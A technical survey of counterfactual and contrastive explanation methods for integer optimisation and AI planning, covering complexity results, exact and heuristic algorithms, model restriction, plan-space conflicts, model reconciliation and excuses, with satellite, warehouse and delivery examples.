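### Why adjustable constraints are harder

When only the objective changes, the feasible plans stay the same, so any rival plan already found remains a rival. If constraints can change too, a correction can also succeed by making a rival infeasible. Engelhardt, Kurtz, Birbil and Ralphs prove in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that, in this case, deciding whether a counterfactual exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even if only one constraint can change.

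Finding a correction that merely makes a plan feasible is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Checking a counterfactual is harder, because it requires solving an integer problem to confirm that no other plan scores better. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems whose solutions a computer could check quickly if it could get an instant answer to any NP question. Typically, the task is to decide whether there is a move to which no reply succeeds. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into the counterfactual problem, so it is as hard as any of them.

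The proof uses a game about a knapsack. A leader may remove up to $k$ items, and a follower then packs the most valuable selection that fits. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether the leader can keep the follower's total below a target $K$ is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The proof turns this game into a counterfactual question by making the follower the planner. The allowed changes add the knapsack's whole capacity to the weights of up to $k$ items, so those items no longer fit. The requested property is a total value of at most $K - 1$, and a suitable change exists exactly when the leader can win. All optimal plans have the same value, so either all of them have the property or none does, and the proof therefore covers both weak and strong counterfactuals.

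Suppose the capacity is 4, the target is 7, and the items have values 5, 4 and 3 and weights 3, 2 and 2. The follower can reach the target by packing the last two items. If the leader removes the item worth 4, the follower's best total is 5. In the planning version, that item's weight instead rises from 2 to 6, so it no longer fits.

The difficulty doesn't depend on limiting the planner's own score, which is an odd request. We can add an item that fills the whole knapsack and is worth $K - 1$ (here 6), and ask for that item to be in the plan. The planner can choose it exactly when no other selection of items reaches $K$. Requests for a single item, like the one for order A, are therefore just as hard in general.

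One practical consequence is that the search for a feasible correction fits into a single mixed-integer program of reasonable size, while no such program can exist for counterfactuals in general unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that the levels of difficulty above NP are no harder than NP itself, which few researchers expect. Assuming no collapse, Engelhardt and colleagues also rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed factor of the smallest change.

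### Does this prove exponential running time?

Engelhardt and colleagues found that running time and memory grew exponentially in their experiments, which they write is "to be expected" for a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem. That expectation is reasonable, but completeness doesn't prove that exponential time is necessary. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, so fast algorithms for counterfactuals would exist. Even if P and NP differ, the necessary time could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$.

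Researchers used to close that second gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, with a computer-checked proof.

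We can therefore no longer argue that an integer planning problem needs exponential time because 3-SAT does. The theorem of Engelhardt and colleagues is unaffected, since it does not assume that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The new algorithm does not carry over directly to counterfactuals. It speeds up the search for a better plan under given parameters, but there can still be exponentially many parameter changes to consider.

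OpenAI's algorithm makes no practical difference to anyone running a planner. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### An exact algorithm for one adjustable constraint

In an example from Engelhardt and colleagues, a planner needs 3 units of something and has three items to choose from, which cost 1, 2 and 2 and supply 1, 3 and 2 units. The cheapest plan is item 2 alone, for 2. The user wants item 3 in the plan, and the amounts supplied by items 2 and 3 can change to any whole number from 0 to 4.

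If item 3 supplied 3 units instead of 2, it would also be enough by itself and would tie with item 2 at a cost of 2. This change is a weak counterfactual with a cost of 1. Lowering item 2's supply from 3 to 2 also costs 1 and produces a tie at 3 between the plan with items 1 and 2 and the plan with items 1 and 3. Making both changes makes item 3 by itself the only plan that costs 2. This is a strong counterfactual, and no other strong counterfactual has a cost below 2.

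The algorithm has to deal with the fact that the planner's best cost moves when the constraint changes. It fixes that cost at a value $v$, finds the smallest change that makes $v$ the best cost and grants the request, and repeats this for every possible $v$. Let $a$ be the adjustable coefficients, $b$ the amount required, $\mathcal{X}$ the fixed rules and $\mathcal{D}$ the plans with the requested property. For a weak counterfactual, each round finds the smallest change that satisfies

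$$
\begin{aligned}
& a^{\top}y \le b - 1 && \text{for every } y \in \mathcal{X} \text{ that costs less than } v,\\
& a^{\top}x \ge b, \quad c^{\top}x = v && \text{for some } x \in \mathcal{X} \cap \mathcal{D}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line makes every cheaper plan miss the requirement by at least one unit, since all numbers are whole and "less than $b$" can be written as "at most $b - 1$". The second line makes a plan with the requested property feasible at exactly $v$. The first line has one rule for each cheaper plan, and the algorithm again adds these rules only as needed. It chooses trial coefficients, finds the cheaper plan that supplies the most under them, and adds a rule against that plan if the plan still meets the requirement.

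Trying every $v$ would take too long, so the algorithm also calculates a lower bound on the size of the change. It drops the second line and finds the smallest change that makes every plan with cost below $v$ impossible. Any answer with cost $v$ or more must also rule out those plans, so its change must be at least this large. The bound never falls as $v$ rises, so the algorithm can stop once the bound reaches the size of the change in the best answer so far.

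In the example, the loop starts at $v = 2$, the lowest cost of any plan with item 3. No cheaper plan supplies 3 units, so raising item 3's supply by 1 is enough. At $v = 3$, all plans that cost 2 or less must fail, including item 2 alone, so item 2 must supply at least one unit less. The bound is therefore 1, no better than the answer already found, and the loop stops without trying 4 or 5. For the strong version, the rules also exclude plans without item 3 that cost exactly $v$. The loop finds the correction that costs 2 at $v = 2$ and again stops at $v = 3$.

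The method depends on a single adjustable constraint. A plan is infeasible if it breaks at least one constraint. When only one can change, this condition is a simple inequality, but when several can, the algorithm must decide which of them each rival plan will break. This adds a set of yes-or-no variables and large constants for every rival, and Engelhardt and colleagues consider the resulting problem intractable even at small sizes. In the satellite example, the margin, cloud limit and contact are already in three separate constraints. But there are only a few dozen settings, so an operator can try them in order of cost and solve the planner's problem twice for each, once with A required and once without.

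The same enumeration works if only the required amount $b$ can change. For knapsack problems with simple requests, Engelhardt and colleagues prove that the enumeration's running time is at most proportional to the number of items and to fixed powers of the amounts in the requirement and the request.

### What the exact algorithm could solve

Engelhardt and colleagues tested it on covering problems like the one above, with 10 to 40 items. Each user request was to include certain items, exclude certain items, or include at least one of a group. The supplies and the requirement could change by up to 5%. Counting weak and strong versions, there were 960 questions, each with a ten-hour limit.

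| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Smallest change found | 668 |
| Proved that no allowed change works | 250 |
| Undecided after ten hours | 42 |

The undecided questions all had 30 or 40 items. Nearly all the impossible ones came from problems in which an item's cost was unrelated to its supply. When cost and supply are correlated, items are almost interchangeable, so a tiny change is enough to swap them. The answers changed the supplies by only 0.25% on average.

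A question involved 1,160 possible values of $v$ on average, and up to 2,590. The lower bound saved more than half of the rounds. The number of rounds depends on the range of the costs, so writing prices in cents when whole euros would be enough can make the same question take many times longer.

In one ten-item problem, the planner needs 2,358 units and buys items 1, 2 and 7, which supply 2,401. The researchers calculated a strong counterfactual for each of the seven items left out. For four of these, the smallest change totals 44 units, just enough to push the current plan one unit below the requirement. To get item 0 into the plan, for instance, items 1, 2 and 7 must supply 9, 5 and 30 units less, while item 0 doesn't change. A supplier who asked what she could do to sell item 0 would learn only that her competitors' products must supply less. This is the smallest change because the change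 space lets every item's supply vary. To answer her question, the change space would have to contain only her own item's supply.

The paper also concludes that item 9 stays out of the plan despite having a very good ratio of cost to supply. But the ratio it prints is supply per unit of cost, and item 9 has the worst of the ten. Item 3 is a better example, since it supplies more per unit of cost than item 0 but needs a change of 64 units, compared with 44 for item 0.

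Problems with many fixed rules can be much easier. Engelhardt and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 44 routing problems with 45 to 262 nodes, in which the planner looks for the shortest path within a resource limit. They looked for the smallest change in resource use, at most 10% per node, that would remove the first node from the path. The algorithm found answers for 22 problems, in 15 seconds on average and 63 at most. Five of these needed no change because an equally short path already avoided the node. It is unclear whether the other 22 have answers.

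### A faster method that gives up certainty

In October 2026 Goerigk and colleagues published a heuristic for problems with several adjustable constraints, building on a description of the parameter settings that work. In their small example, the planner must choose two of three items, which cost 3, 1 and 2. The chosen items must together supply at least 10 units. Item 3 supplies 3, while items 1 and 2 supply the adjustable amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$. The user wants item 3 in the plan.

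| Plan | Cost | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|
| Items 2 and 3 | 3 | $a_2 \ge 7$ |
| Items 1 and 2 | 4 | $a_1 + a_2 \ge 10$ |
| Items 1 and 3 | 5 | $a_1 \ge 7$ |

The request succeeds if $a_2 \ge 7$, because the cheapest plan then includes item 3. It also succeeds if $a_1 \ge 7$ and $a_1 + a_2 < 10$, because the plan without item 3 is then impossible. The settings that work form two regions with straight edges, and each edge marks where some plan becomes feasible. If the present values are $a_1 = 8$ and $a_2 = 3$, the smallest change that succeeds is to reduce the total supply by slightly more than 1, while the other region is 4 away.

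Goerigk and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The settings that work form a union of polyhedra, which are regions bounded by flat surfaces. Under mild conditions, the nearest such setting either leaves a constraint's numbers unchanged or makes some plan satisfy that constraint with equality.

The number of regions can be exponential, so the heuristic approximates them with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that separates settings that probably work from those that don't. Ordinary decision trees test one number at a time, such as whether $a_1$ is at least 7, so they can only approximate a sloping edge like $a_1 + a_2 = 10$ with steps. This tree instead tests whether particular plans are feasible. Three tests reproduce the example exactly. If items 2 and 3 are feasible together, the request succeeds. If not, it fails when items 1 and 2 are feasible together. In the remaining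 cases, it succeeds if items 1 and 3 are feasible together.

To build the tree, the heuristic draws random parameter settings around the current one and widens the range until at least one works. It checks each setting by solving the planner's problem with and without the request and comparing the two values. The plans found in these checks become the candidate questions, so finding them takes no extra computation. The heuristic then computes the nearest setting in every part of the tree marked as successful. Finally, it tests these settings, samples more around them, and moves the ones that work back towards the current parameters as long as they still work.

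Goerigk and colleagues used 159 of the earlier covering problems for the comparison with the exact algorithm, leaving out those that needed no change or provably had no answer. Both methods found an answer for 125 of them.

| Method | Median size of change | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 36 | 989 s |
| Tree with plans as questions | 37 | 21 s |
| Ordinary tree, same refinements | 43 | 30 s |
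| Random settings only | 77 | 10 s |

The medians slightly overstate the heuristic's performance. Its parameters could take fractional values, which sometimes allow a smaller change than the whole numbers used by the exact algorithm. Its answers also compared less well with the exact algorithm's on problems where even the smallest change was large. On 13 of the 159 problems, only the exact algorithm found an answer, and on two only the heuristic did.

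The harder test was facility location, where the planner decides which facilities to open and how to supply 50 customers from them. Each request was to open or close one randomly chosen facility out of 16 to 50, and every demand and capacity could change by up to 100%. The exact algorithm can't handle this many adjustable constraints, so nobody knows how large the smallest changes are. The heuristics found an answer for 41 of the 50 openings and 41 of the 50 closings. For closings, the plan-based tree found much smaller changes than the alternatives. For openings, an ordinary tree without refinements did slightly better and was much faster.

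In both experiments, the check treats the costs with and without the request as equal if they differ by no more than 0.02%. If the best facility plan costs a million, a plan that costs 200 more would still pass as optimal.

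## Contrastive explanation of planners: this plan rather than that one

A contrastive explanation compares the planner's plan with an alternative the user had in mind and, unlike a correction, does not change the planner's settings. Much of the work on such explanations comes from AI planning, the field concerned with computing sequences of actions, such as driving and loading, to reach a goal.

### The contrast case

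Someone who asks why P happened usually means why P happened rather than Q. Q is the contrast case, or foil, which people often leave unsaid. When somebody asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story and draw on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of such questions. According to Lipton, we explain why P happened rather than Q by naming a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. The explanation can leave out everything the two cases share, so it is shorter than a full causal history.

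For example, once the operator has cut the storage margin, orders A and B both have a usable window, a later contact and enough memory. The planner chose B over A because B is worth 6 and A is worth 3. The conditions that both orders meet don't explain that choice.

Papers on explaining planners usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research. According to Lera-Leri and colleagues, its main findings are that people explain by contrast and as part of a conversation, select one or two causes, and find causes more useful than statistics.

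Krarup and colleagues tested whether questions about plans fit this pattern. They showed 15 people videos of three plans whose rules the participants knew, and collected 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and 151 asked for a contrast about a particular decision. The most common kind (75 questions) asked why an action was in the plan. Only 17 asked why an action was missing, which is what a rejected customer wants to know. But the participants had no requests of their own in the plans, so real customers would probably ask different questions.

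### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Krarup and colleagues turn the foil into a constraint, a method they call model restriction. The input is the planning model, the plan and a question in one of seven fixed forms, such as why an action is not in the plan. The software adds the constraint, runs the same planner again, and checks the new plan against the original model. It then shows the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs. The user can also ask about the new plan, which adds another constraint.

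In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, must move two pallets. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.0 time units. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom drives to its location early in the plan. The software creates a version of the loading action that also records that it has happened, and adds this record to the goal. In the new plan, Tom delivers the second pallet, but Jerry has to wait for Tom to move out of the way, and the job takes 23.5 time units.

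Krarup and colleagues' method adds the user's alternative, called the foil, to the planning problem as a constraint. An added constraint can only rule plans out, so the method can never make an impossible request possible. If no plan satisfies the foil, Krarup and colleagues do not explain why.

*RADAR-X* (2020) is an interface for users who suggest several actions at once. It searches for sets of suggested actions that no plan can contain together. Alternatively, it finds the largest sets that a plan can contain together, asks the user which she prefers, and suggests a plan built around that set. The number of possible sets doubles with each suggested action, so both searches soon require a lot of computation.

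The planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user meant. Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom does not set up shelf 4. In the new plan Tom sets it up, but neither robot uses it and the job takes three units longer. They then required the action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.0 units, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. This meets the stricter condition, but few users would have had it in mind.

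In a test with 840 randomly generated questions, the median extra planning time was below four seconds for every problem. The planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 questions, and a user could not tell whether those alternatives were impossible or only hard to find. Some forced alternatives were better than the original plan, including one that shortened a plan of 256 units by 85. This can happen because the planner does not guarantee optimal plans, and the answer to "why P rather than Q?" is then that the planner did not find Q. With an exact solver, forcing in an alternative can never improve the score.

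The researchers also asked 20 volunteers to use the software on the warehouse plan. All of them saw two plans, but only ten saw the differences and costs highlighted. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The significance test appears to treat every rating as independent, although each person gave several, so the difference is less certain than it looks. The study did not include a group that saw no alternative plan, and it measured satisfaction, not understanding. Some participants still wanted to know the reasoning behind the planner's choices, which a comparison of two plans does not supply.

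### What every alternative has to give up

A single alternative plan may give up something that another plan with the same property could keep. Eifler et al., in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, therefore compute what every plan with that property must give up.

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool for this. It takes a planning task with limited resources and a list of plan properties, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the same truck carries packages 0 and 2". It then finds every minimal set of properties that no plan can satisfy together. These sets are conflicts like those of the satellite model, except that only the user's wishes can be removed and the rules of the task stay fixed. When the user asks why the plan lacks a property, the tool lists the conflicts between that property and the ones the plan already has.

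Their example has two trucks with fuel for three road sections each, five packages, and eleven properties with ten conflicts among them. One conflict is that no plan can both keep the red truck off the road from the café to the packing station and have one truck carry packages 0 and 2. If the user asks why the red truck takes that road, the answer is that otherwise no single truck could deliver both packages.

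In the satellite example, the wishes are "A is in the schedule" and "B is in the schedule". At the present settings, A is a conflict by itself. After the margin cut, A and B conflict with each other, and with window 1 open there is no conflict. The method needs no scores or weights, so it suits people who cannot put numbers on their preferences, but it does not show that B is worth twice as much as A. Its answers can include only wishes that someone has entered.

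Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, add the sets of wishes that a user could drop to resolve the conflicts. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and the cooking both need the evening. If the parent asks how to find time for cooking, the answer is to cancel the match. This changes the list of wishes but not the task itself, so the answer cannot be to move the match to another evening. The number of options is also a problem, because 19 goals in their main experiment produced 224 conflicts and 313 ways to resolve them, and somebody has to select which ones the user sees.

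Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool on six planning researchers, who earned points for the properties their plans satisfied. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 of 14 points, in 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who could not, two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten rounds, and one gave up after five. Eifler and Hoffmann admit that assigning points contradicts their assumption that users cannot express their preferences as numbers, but volunteers have no preferences of their own about a fictional delivery. A much larger study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), compared users with and without the explanations in three planning domains, with 100 crowd workers per domain. The explanations helped people find better trade-offs. No other contrastive method described here has comparable evidence from users. In the study by Fouilhé and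 colleagues, all 131 participants had conflict explanations, and they scored almost the same whether a language model or a fixed template worded them.

### Changing what the person believes

Sometimes a person objects to a plan because she is mistaken about the task. In 2017 Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati proposed model reconciliation for such cases. Their method searches for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look optimal to her once she knew them.

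Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give a version in logic. Let $K$ be the planner's knowledge, $K_h$ the person's, and $\varphi$ the statement that needs explaining. An explanation consists of statements $\varepsilon^{+}$ for her to accept and statements $\varepsilon^{-}$ for her to give up, such that

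$$(K_h \cup \varepsilon^{+}) \setminus \varepsilon^{-} \models \varphi, \qquad \varepsilon^{+} \subseteq K, \quad \varepsilon^{-} \subseteq K_h,$$

where $\models$ means "implies". Suppose the planner's knowledge is that $a$ is true and that $a$ implies both $b$ and $c$. The person knows that $a$ implies $b$ but believes that $a$ is false. To convince her of $b$, it is enough to replace "not $a$" with "$a$", and nobody needs to mention $c$.

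This search resembles the search for a minimal correction, but it minimises the change to a person's beliefs and leaves every limit and contact as it is. The two can give very different answers. Suppose A's customer knows about order B but not about the cloud limit, the missing contact or the storage margin. She expects a schedule with both orders and a score of 9, but the actual schedule contains only B. One fact is enough to reconcile her with it, for example that the forecast for window 1 exceeds the cloud limit. She then thinks that A and B compete for satellite 2, and that B was chosen because it scores 6 and A scores 3.

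But she still believes A would fit in satellite 2's memory. She might pay for a higher priority, which won't help while the margin is in place, or accept a cloudier picture, which won't help without a contact. The explanation contains only true statements and makes the schedule look right, but it is bad advice for getting A scheduled.

Vasileiou and colleagues note that the method usually assumes that the planner's model is correct, that the planner has at least an approximate model of the person's beliefs, and that neither model contains uncertainty. Their own paper drops the last assumption by attaching probabilities to beliefs. Krarup and colleagues doubt that software can know a user's model, and note that finding optimal plans is undecidable for general problems with time and quantities. For an operator, the riskiest assumption is that the planner's model is correct. If a ground station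 has just offered her a slot that is not yet in the model, reconciliation would replace her correct belief with the planner's outdated one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, discuss how the same techniques can be used to lie and deceive.

### Reasons and losses in optimisation models

X-MILP, a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues, takes a mixed-integer program, its optimal plan and a question about that plan. It translates the question into constraints that require something the plan lacks or forbid something it contains. It also requires the new plan to score at least as well as the optimal one. Unless another plan ties with it, no plan satisfies all the constraints, and the solver can extract a minimal infeasible subset of them.

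In their example, a project of 30 activities takes 43 time units, and the user asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41. The method requires activity 24 to finish by time 40 and the whole project to finish by time 43. It draws each constraint in the resulting conflict as a node and connects two nodes if their constraints share a decision. Each node's label is a sentence that an expert has written for that type of constraint, such as "activity 3 must be complete before activity 7 starts".

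The graph of a minimal conflict is always connected. If it had two separate pieces, the constraints in each piece would have a solution, because any smaller part of a minimal conflict can be satisfied. The pieces would share no decisions, so combining their solutions would satisfy every constraint, and there would be no conflict.

For the question "why B rather than A?" after the margin cut, the conflict has four members:

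- the schedule contains A;
- satellite 1 has no contact after window 1;
- A's window on satellite 2 overlaps B's;
- the schedule scores at least 6.

Every pair is connected except the missing contact and the overlap, which concern different satellites. The explanation follows from the list: A needs window 2, which excludes B, and without B the score is below 6. But the connections have no direction, so the reader has to work out the order of these steps. As in A's earlier conflicts, the cloud limit could replace the missing contact.

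In tests on 1,440 scheduling problems, the median time was 3.3 seconds to produce an explanation and 31.2 seconds to solve the problem. Auctions, in which the planner picks the most valuable set of compatible bids, were harder to explain. For one type of auction with 100 or 200 bids, extracting a conflict took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as finding the best plan. The researchers did not test the graphs on users.

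Following Miller, Lera-Leri and colleagues prefer reasons to numerical comparisons, so the graph does not show how much worse the alternative is. If A were worth 5.9 instead of 3, the graph would be the same, but an operator might well insist on A.

Khan reports that number and lists the orders that would drop out. With the margin cut, forcing in A displaces B and lowers the value from 6 to 3.

Khan then checks each displaced order separately and takes it off the list if it could stay in the schedule alongside the forced order. Here A and B cannot both be in the schedule, so B stays on the list. With several displaced orders, this check can remove orders that really were displaced. Suppose a satellite has 4 GB free and the schedule contains two 2 GB orders worth 5 each. The operator forces in order D, which needs 1 GB and is worth 1. The best use of the remaining 3 GB is a 3 GB order worth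 6, so both old orders drop out and the score falls from 10 to 7. But D fits alongside either of them, so the check would remove both, and the operator would see a loss of 3 with no displaced orders. Listing the actual differences between the two schedules avoids this error. Khan tested correctness only on the seven infeasible orders, so the accuracy of these lists is untested.

### When an operator needs both

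Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, sort explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations answer "why?", contrastive ones answer "why not?" and "what if?", and actionable ones answer "how can I get a better result?". A correction is an actionable explanation, and they found few of these in their survey of reasoning systems.

Comparing plans does little to help the operator at the original settings, because forcing in A leaves no feasible second schedule to compare. She needs a correction, but its cost leaves out displaced orders such as B, so she also needs to compare plans. If she does this for every correction she is considering, she can weigh the displaced orders together with the correction's cost.

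The comparison, like the minimum score of a relative counterfactual, has to use the original priorities. Otherwise, raising A's priority would hide the loss of B.

A comparison is enough by itself if none of the settings can change, or if the operator only wants to check the planner's choice. It doesn't need a set of allowed changes or weights for them, which people have to guess for a correction. A correction is enough by itself if it displaces nothing.

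An operator can see both orders, but telling A's customer that the planner chose B over A reveals that somebody else has ordered a picture, and perhaps what it is worth. A correction limited to things the customer controls, such as a smaller image or a later deadline, reveals much less about the other orders.

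## Changing the planning task so that a plan exists

Comparing plans doesn't help when a planner finds no plan. Planners that direct robots and deliveries search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, and they can easily fail to find one. The operator then needs to know what changes to the task would make a plan possible.

### What a planning task contains

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, use the standard definition, in which a task has four parts:

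- facts, each true or false, such as "the truck is at the depot";
- actions, each with a precondition (what must hold before the action) and effects (the facts it makes true or false);
- an initial state, which gives every fact a value;
- a goal, a condition that must hold at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which every precondition holds when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action.

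In their example, a truck, some meat and some coffee are at a depot, and the driver is at a coffee shop. The goal is to get the meat to a butchery and the coffee to the coffee shop. The actions are loading, unloading and driving. Driving requires the driver and the truck to be in the same place, with a road from there to the destination. No plan exists because the driver can't walk to the truck.

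Khan's satellite model lists every possible pass in advance and chooses among them. A symbolic planner has no such list, since it must also work out how many actions it needs and in what order. A symbolic task can still include the settings from the satellite example. An extra ground contact is a fact in the initial state, while the cloud limit and the storage margin belong to the precondition for taking a picture.

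### Excuses

Research on changing such tasks began with a household robot whose sensors often failed. When its camera missed an object on a table, the planner couldn't plan any job that needed that object. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) wanted the robot to tell its user what was wrong. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* defines an excuse as a change to the initial state after which a plan exists. An excuse may add objects, such as a new key, but not delete them. It can't change the goal, because dropping a goal doesn't explain why the robot can't reach it. It also can't change the actions, because there are far more ways to change those.

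The easiest change is to start with the goal already achieved. Göbelbecker and colleagues prevent this by forbidding changes to any fact that contributes to the goal. A fact contributes if, in some state where the goal fails, setting that fact alone would achieve the goal. For order A, this rules out changing the starting state so that A's picture is already on the ground.

The rule still allows excuses that leave the robot only the last step to do. In another of their examples, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 to room 2, and both are locked. Key 1 is in room 2 and key 2 is in room 1, so each key is behind the door that the other key opens. The rule forbids starting the robot in room 1, but the task becomes solvable if door 1 is unlocked, if key 1 is in room 0, or if door 2 is unlocked so that the robot can fetch key 1.

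Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow the choice of excuses in stages. An excuse is *acceptable* if no smaller subset of its changes would make a plan possible. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving one would be enough. To find a *good* excuse, they check whether the robot could have made the change itself under some other excuse. It could have unlocked door 1 if key 1 had been in room 0, so they prefer the excuse that moves the key over the one that unlocks the door. Repeating this test usually leads to facts that no action can change.

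Here it leads in a circle, because with door 2 unlocked, the robot can eventually fetch key 2 and use it to unlock door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues count all the excuses in such a circle as good. This weakens the definition, which then appears to admit an unlocked door 1, an excuse they call unsatisfactory. The robot could walk through door 1, take key 2 and open door 2, so this excuse seems to belong to the same circle.

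A *perfect* excuse is a good one with the lowest cost. As with corrections, somebody has to set the prices.

#### Finding excuses with an ordinary planner

Göbelbecker and colleagues turn the search for an excuse into another planning task. They add actions that change the initial state, and a fact that blocks these actions after the first ordinary action. Each change has a higher cost than any sequence of ordinary actions, so a planner that minimises cost makes as few changes as possible. If the result changes only facts that no ordinary action could change, it is a perfect excuse. Otherwise the program searches again, this time for an excuse for the changes that the robot could have made itself.

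They tested this on competition problems about logistics, planetary rovers and storage, which they made unsolvable by deleting facts or objects, such as all the trucks in a city. They ran the planner once with a fast search, which doesn't guarantee the lowest cost, and once with an optimal search. On a logistics problem with many deletions, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in 1 second, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. On one rover problem, the fast search returned an excuse with a cost of 5, when the lowest possible was 2. On problems with circles of locked rooms, the optimal search handled up to 12 rooms within the half-hour limit.

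### Counterfactual scenarios

Gigante and colleagues extend the idea to tasks that already have plans, but not the plans the user wants. The user states the requested property in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events, such as "the truck visits the coffee shop before the butchery". The initial state, the goal and the preconditions of actions may change, but not their effects, because changing effects could easily create actions that would be hard to find in practice, such as one that uses no fuel.

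An *existential* scenario is the smallest change after which at least one plan has the requested property. A *universal* scenario is the smallest change after which a plan exists and every plan has the property. The universal version resembles a strong counterfactual, but it covers all valid plans rather than only the best ones, because these tasks have no objective for ranking plans.

For the delivery task, an existential scenario moves the driver to the depot, so the truck can take the meat to the butchery and the coffee to the shop. If the user wants at least one plan that visits the coffee shop first, the scenario also has to deal with the lack of a road from the shop to the butchery, so it weakens the precondition for driving between them. If the user wants every plan to end with the truck back at the depot, a universal scenario adds "the truck is at the depot" to the goal.

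#### What counts as one change

Each change to the initial state gives one fact a new value, so moving the driver takes two changes, making "the driver is at the coffee shop" false and "the driver is at the depot" true. Making only the second change is enough for a plan to exist, but it puts the driver in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues prevent this by adding plausibility conditions to the requested property. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid it by giving each object a position that can have only one value.

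For goals and preconditions, one change adds or removes a single state, meaning one complete assignment of true or false to all the facts. This measure doesn't fit the examples. The delivery task has 20 facts if we count twelve positions, two for goods inside the truck and six possible roads. Dropping the requirement of a road from the shop to the butchery would allow the drive in 131,072 more states, which counts as 131,072 changes. The minimal scenario needs only one change, which allows the truck to drive without a road in a single state, for example one where the coffee is at the shop and the meat is still on board.

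The same happens with the goal. Requiring the truck to end at the depot removes another 131,072 states, but removing two is enough because no plan can reach the others. In those two states, both deliveries are complete and the truck and driver are together at either the butchery or the coffee shop. A user would rather hear "build a road" or "end at the depot" than either of the smallest changes.

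#### Copies of actions that carry a price

The measure still allows a neat proof that existential scenarios with changed preconditions can be found with about as much memory as a plan. Gigante and colleagues give every action a relaxed copy that has the same effects but no precondition. They count each use of a copy as 1 and each use of an original action as 0, then look for the sequence with the lowest total that reaches the goal and has the requested property.

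In the example, the lowest-cost sequence loads both goods, drives to the coffee shop, unloads the coffee, uses the relaxed copy to drive to the butchery, and unloads the meat. Its cost is 1. The real precondition has to admit the state in which the sequence used the copy. In general, adding all such states to the preconditions makes the sequence a valid plan, and the cost of this change equals the cost of the sequence. A lower-cost scenario would contain a plan that uses fewer relaxed copies, so the lowest-cost sequence gives the smallest change. The copies play the same role as slack variables in a mixed-integer program.

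### Why this is mostly no harder than planning

With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Such a plan can be too long to write down, but a search that generates it one action at a time only has to store the current state. Planning therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input size, however long it takes. It is also complete for that class. Gigante and colleagues found the same difficulty for nearly all their scenarios.

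| What may change | Some plan has the property | Every plan has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Goal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions | PSPACE-complete | In NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$ |

For changes to the initial state, a program can try every changed state within the budget in turn. There may be exponentially many, but it can reuse the same memory for each. To check that every plan has the property, the program searches for a plan without it, which it can also do in that memory. Göbelbecker and colleagues had proved a similar result for excuses, provided that the number of new objects is limited. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, because the new objects could serve as a computer's memory, and an excuse would exist exactly when that computer eventually stops.

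Integer programs differ because their plans are short enough to write down and check quickly. Finding a feasible plan is therefore in NP, and a second search, for better rival plans, raises the complexity of integer counterfactuals to $\Sigma_2^p$. PSPACE contains both classes, so the second search can be done within it. The result for symbolic planners thus reflects the difficulty of planning as much as the ease of finding scenarios.

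Gigante and colleagues take the results as a sign that their approach is practical, but they did not test a program. A problem in the same complexity class as planning can still take much longer to solve. Trying every initial state with up to two changes means searching for a plan from 211 states in the delivery task. With 200 facts and up to five changes, it means searching from about 2.6 billion.

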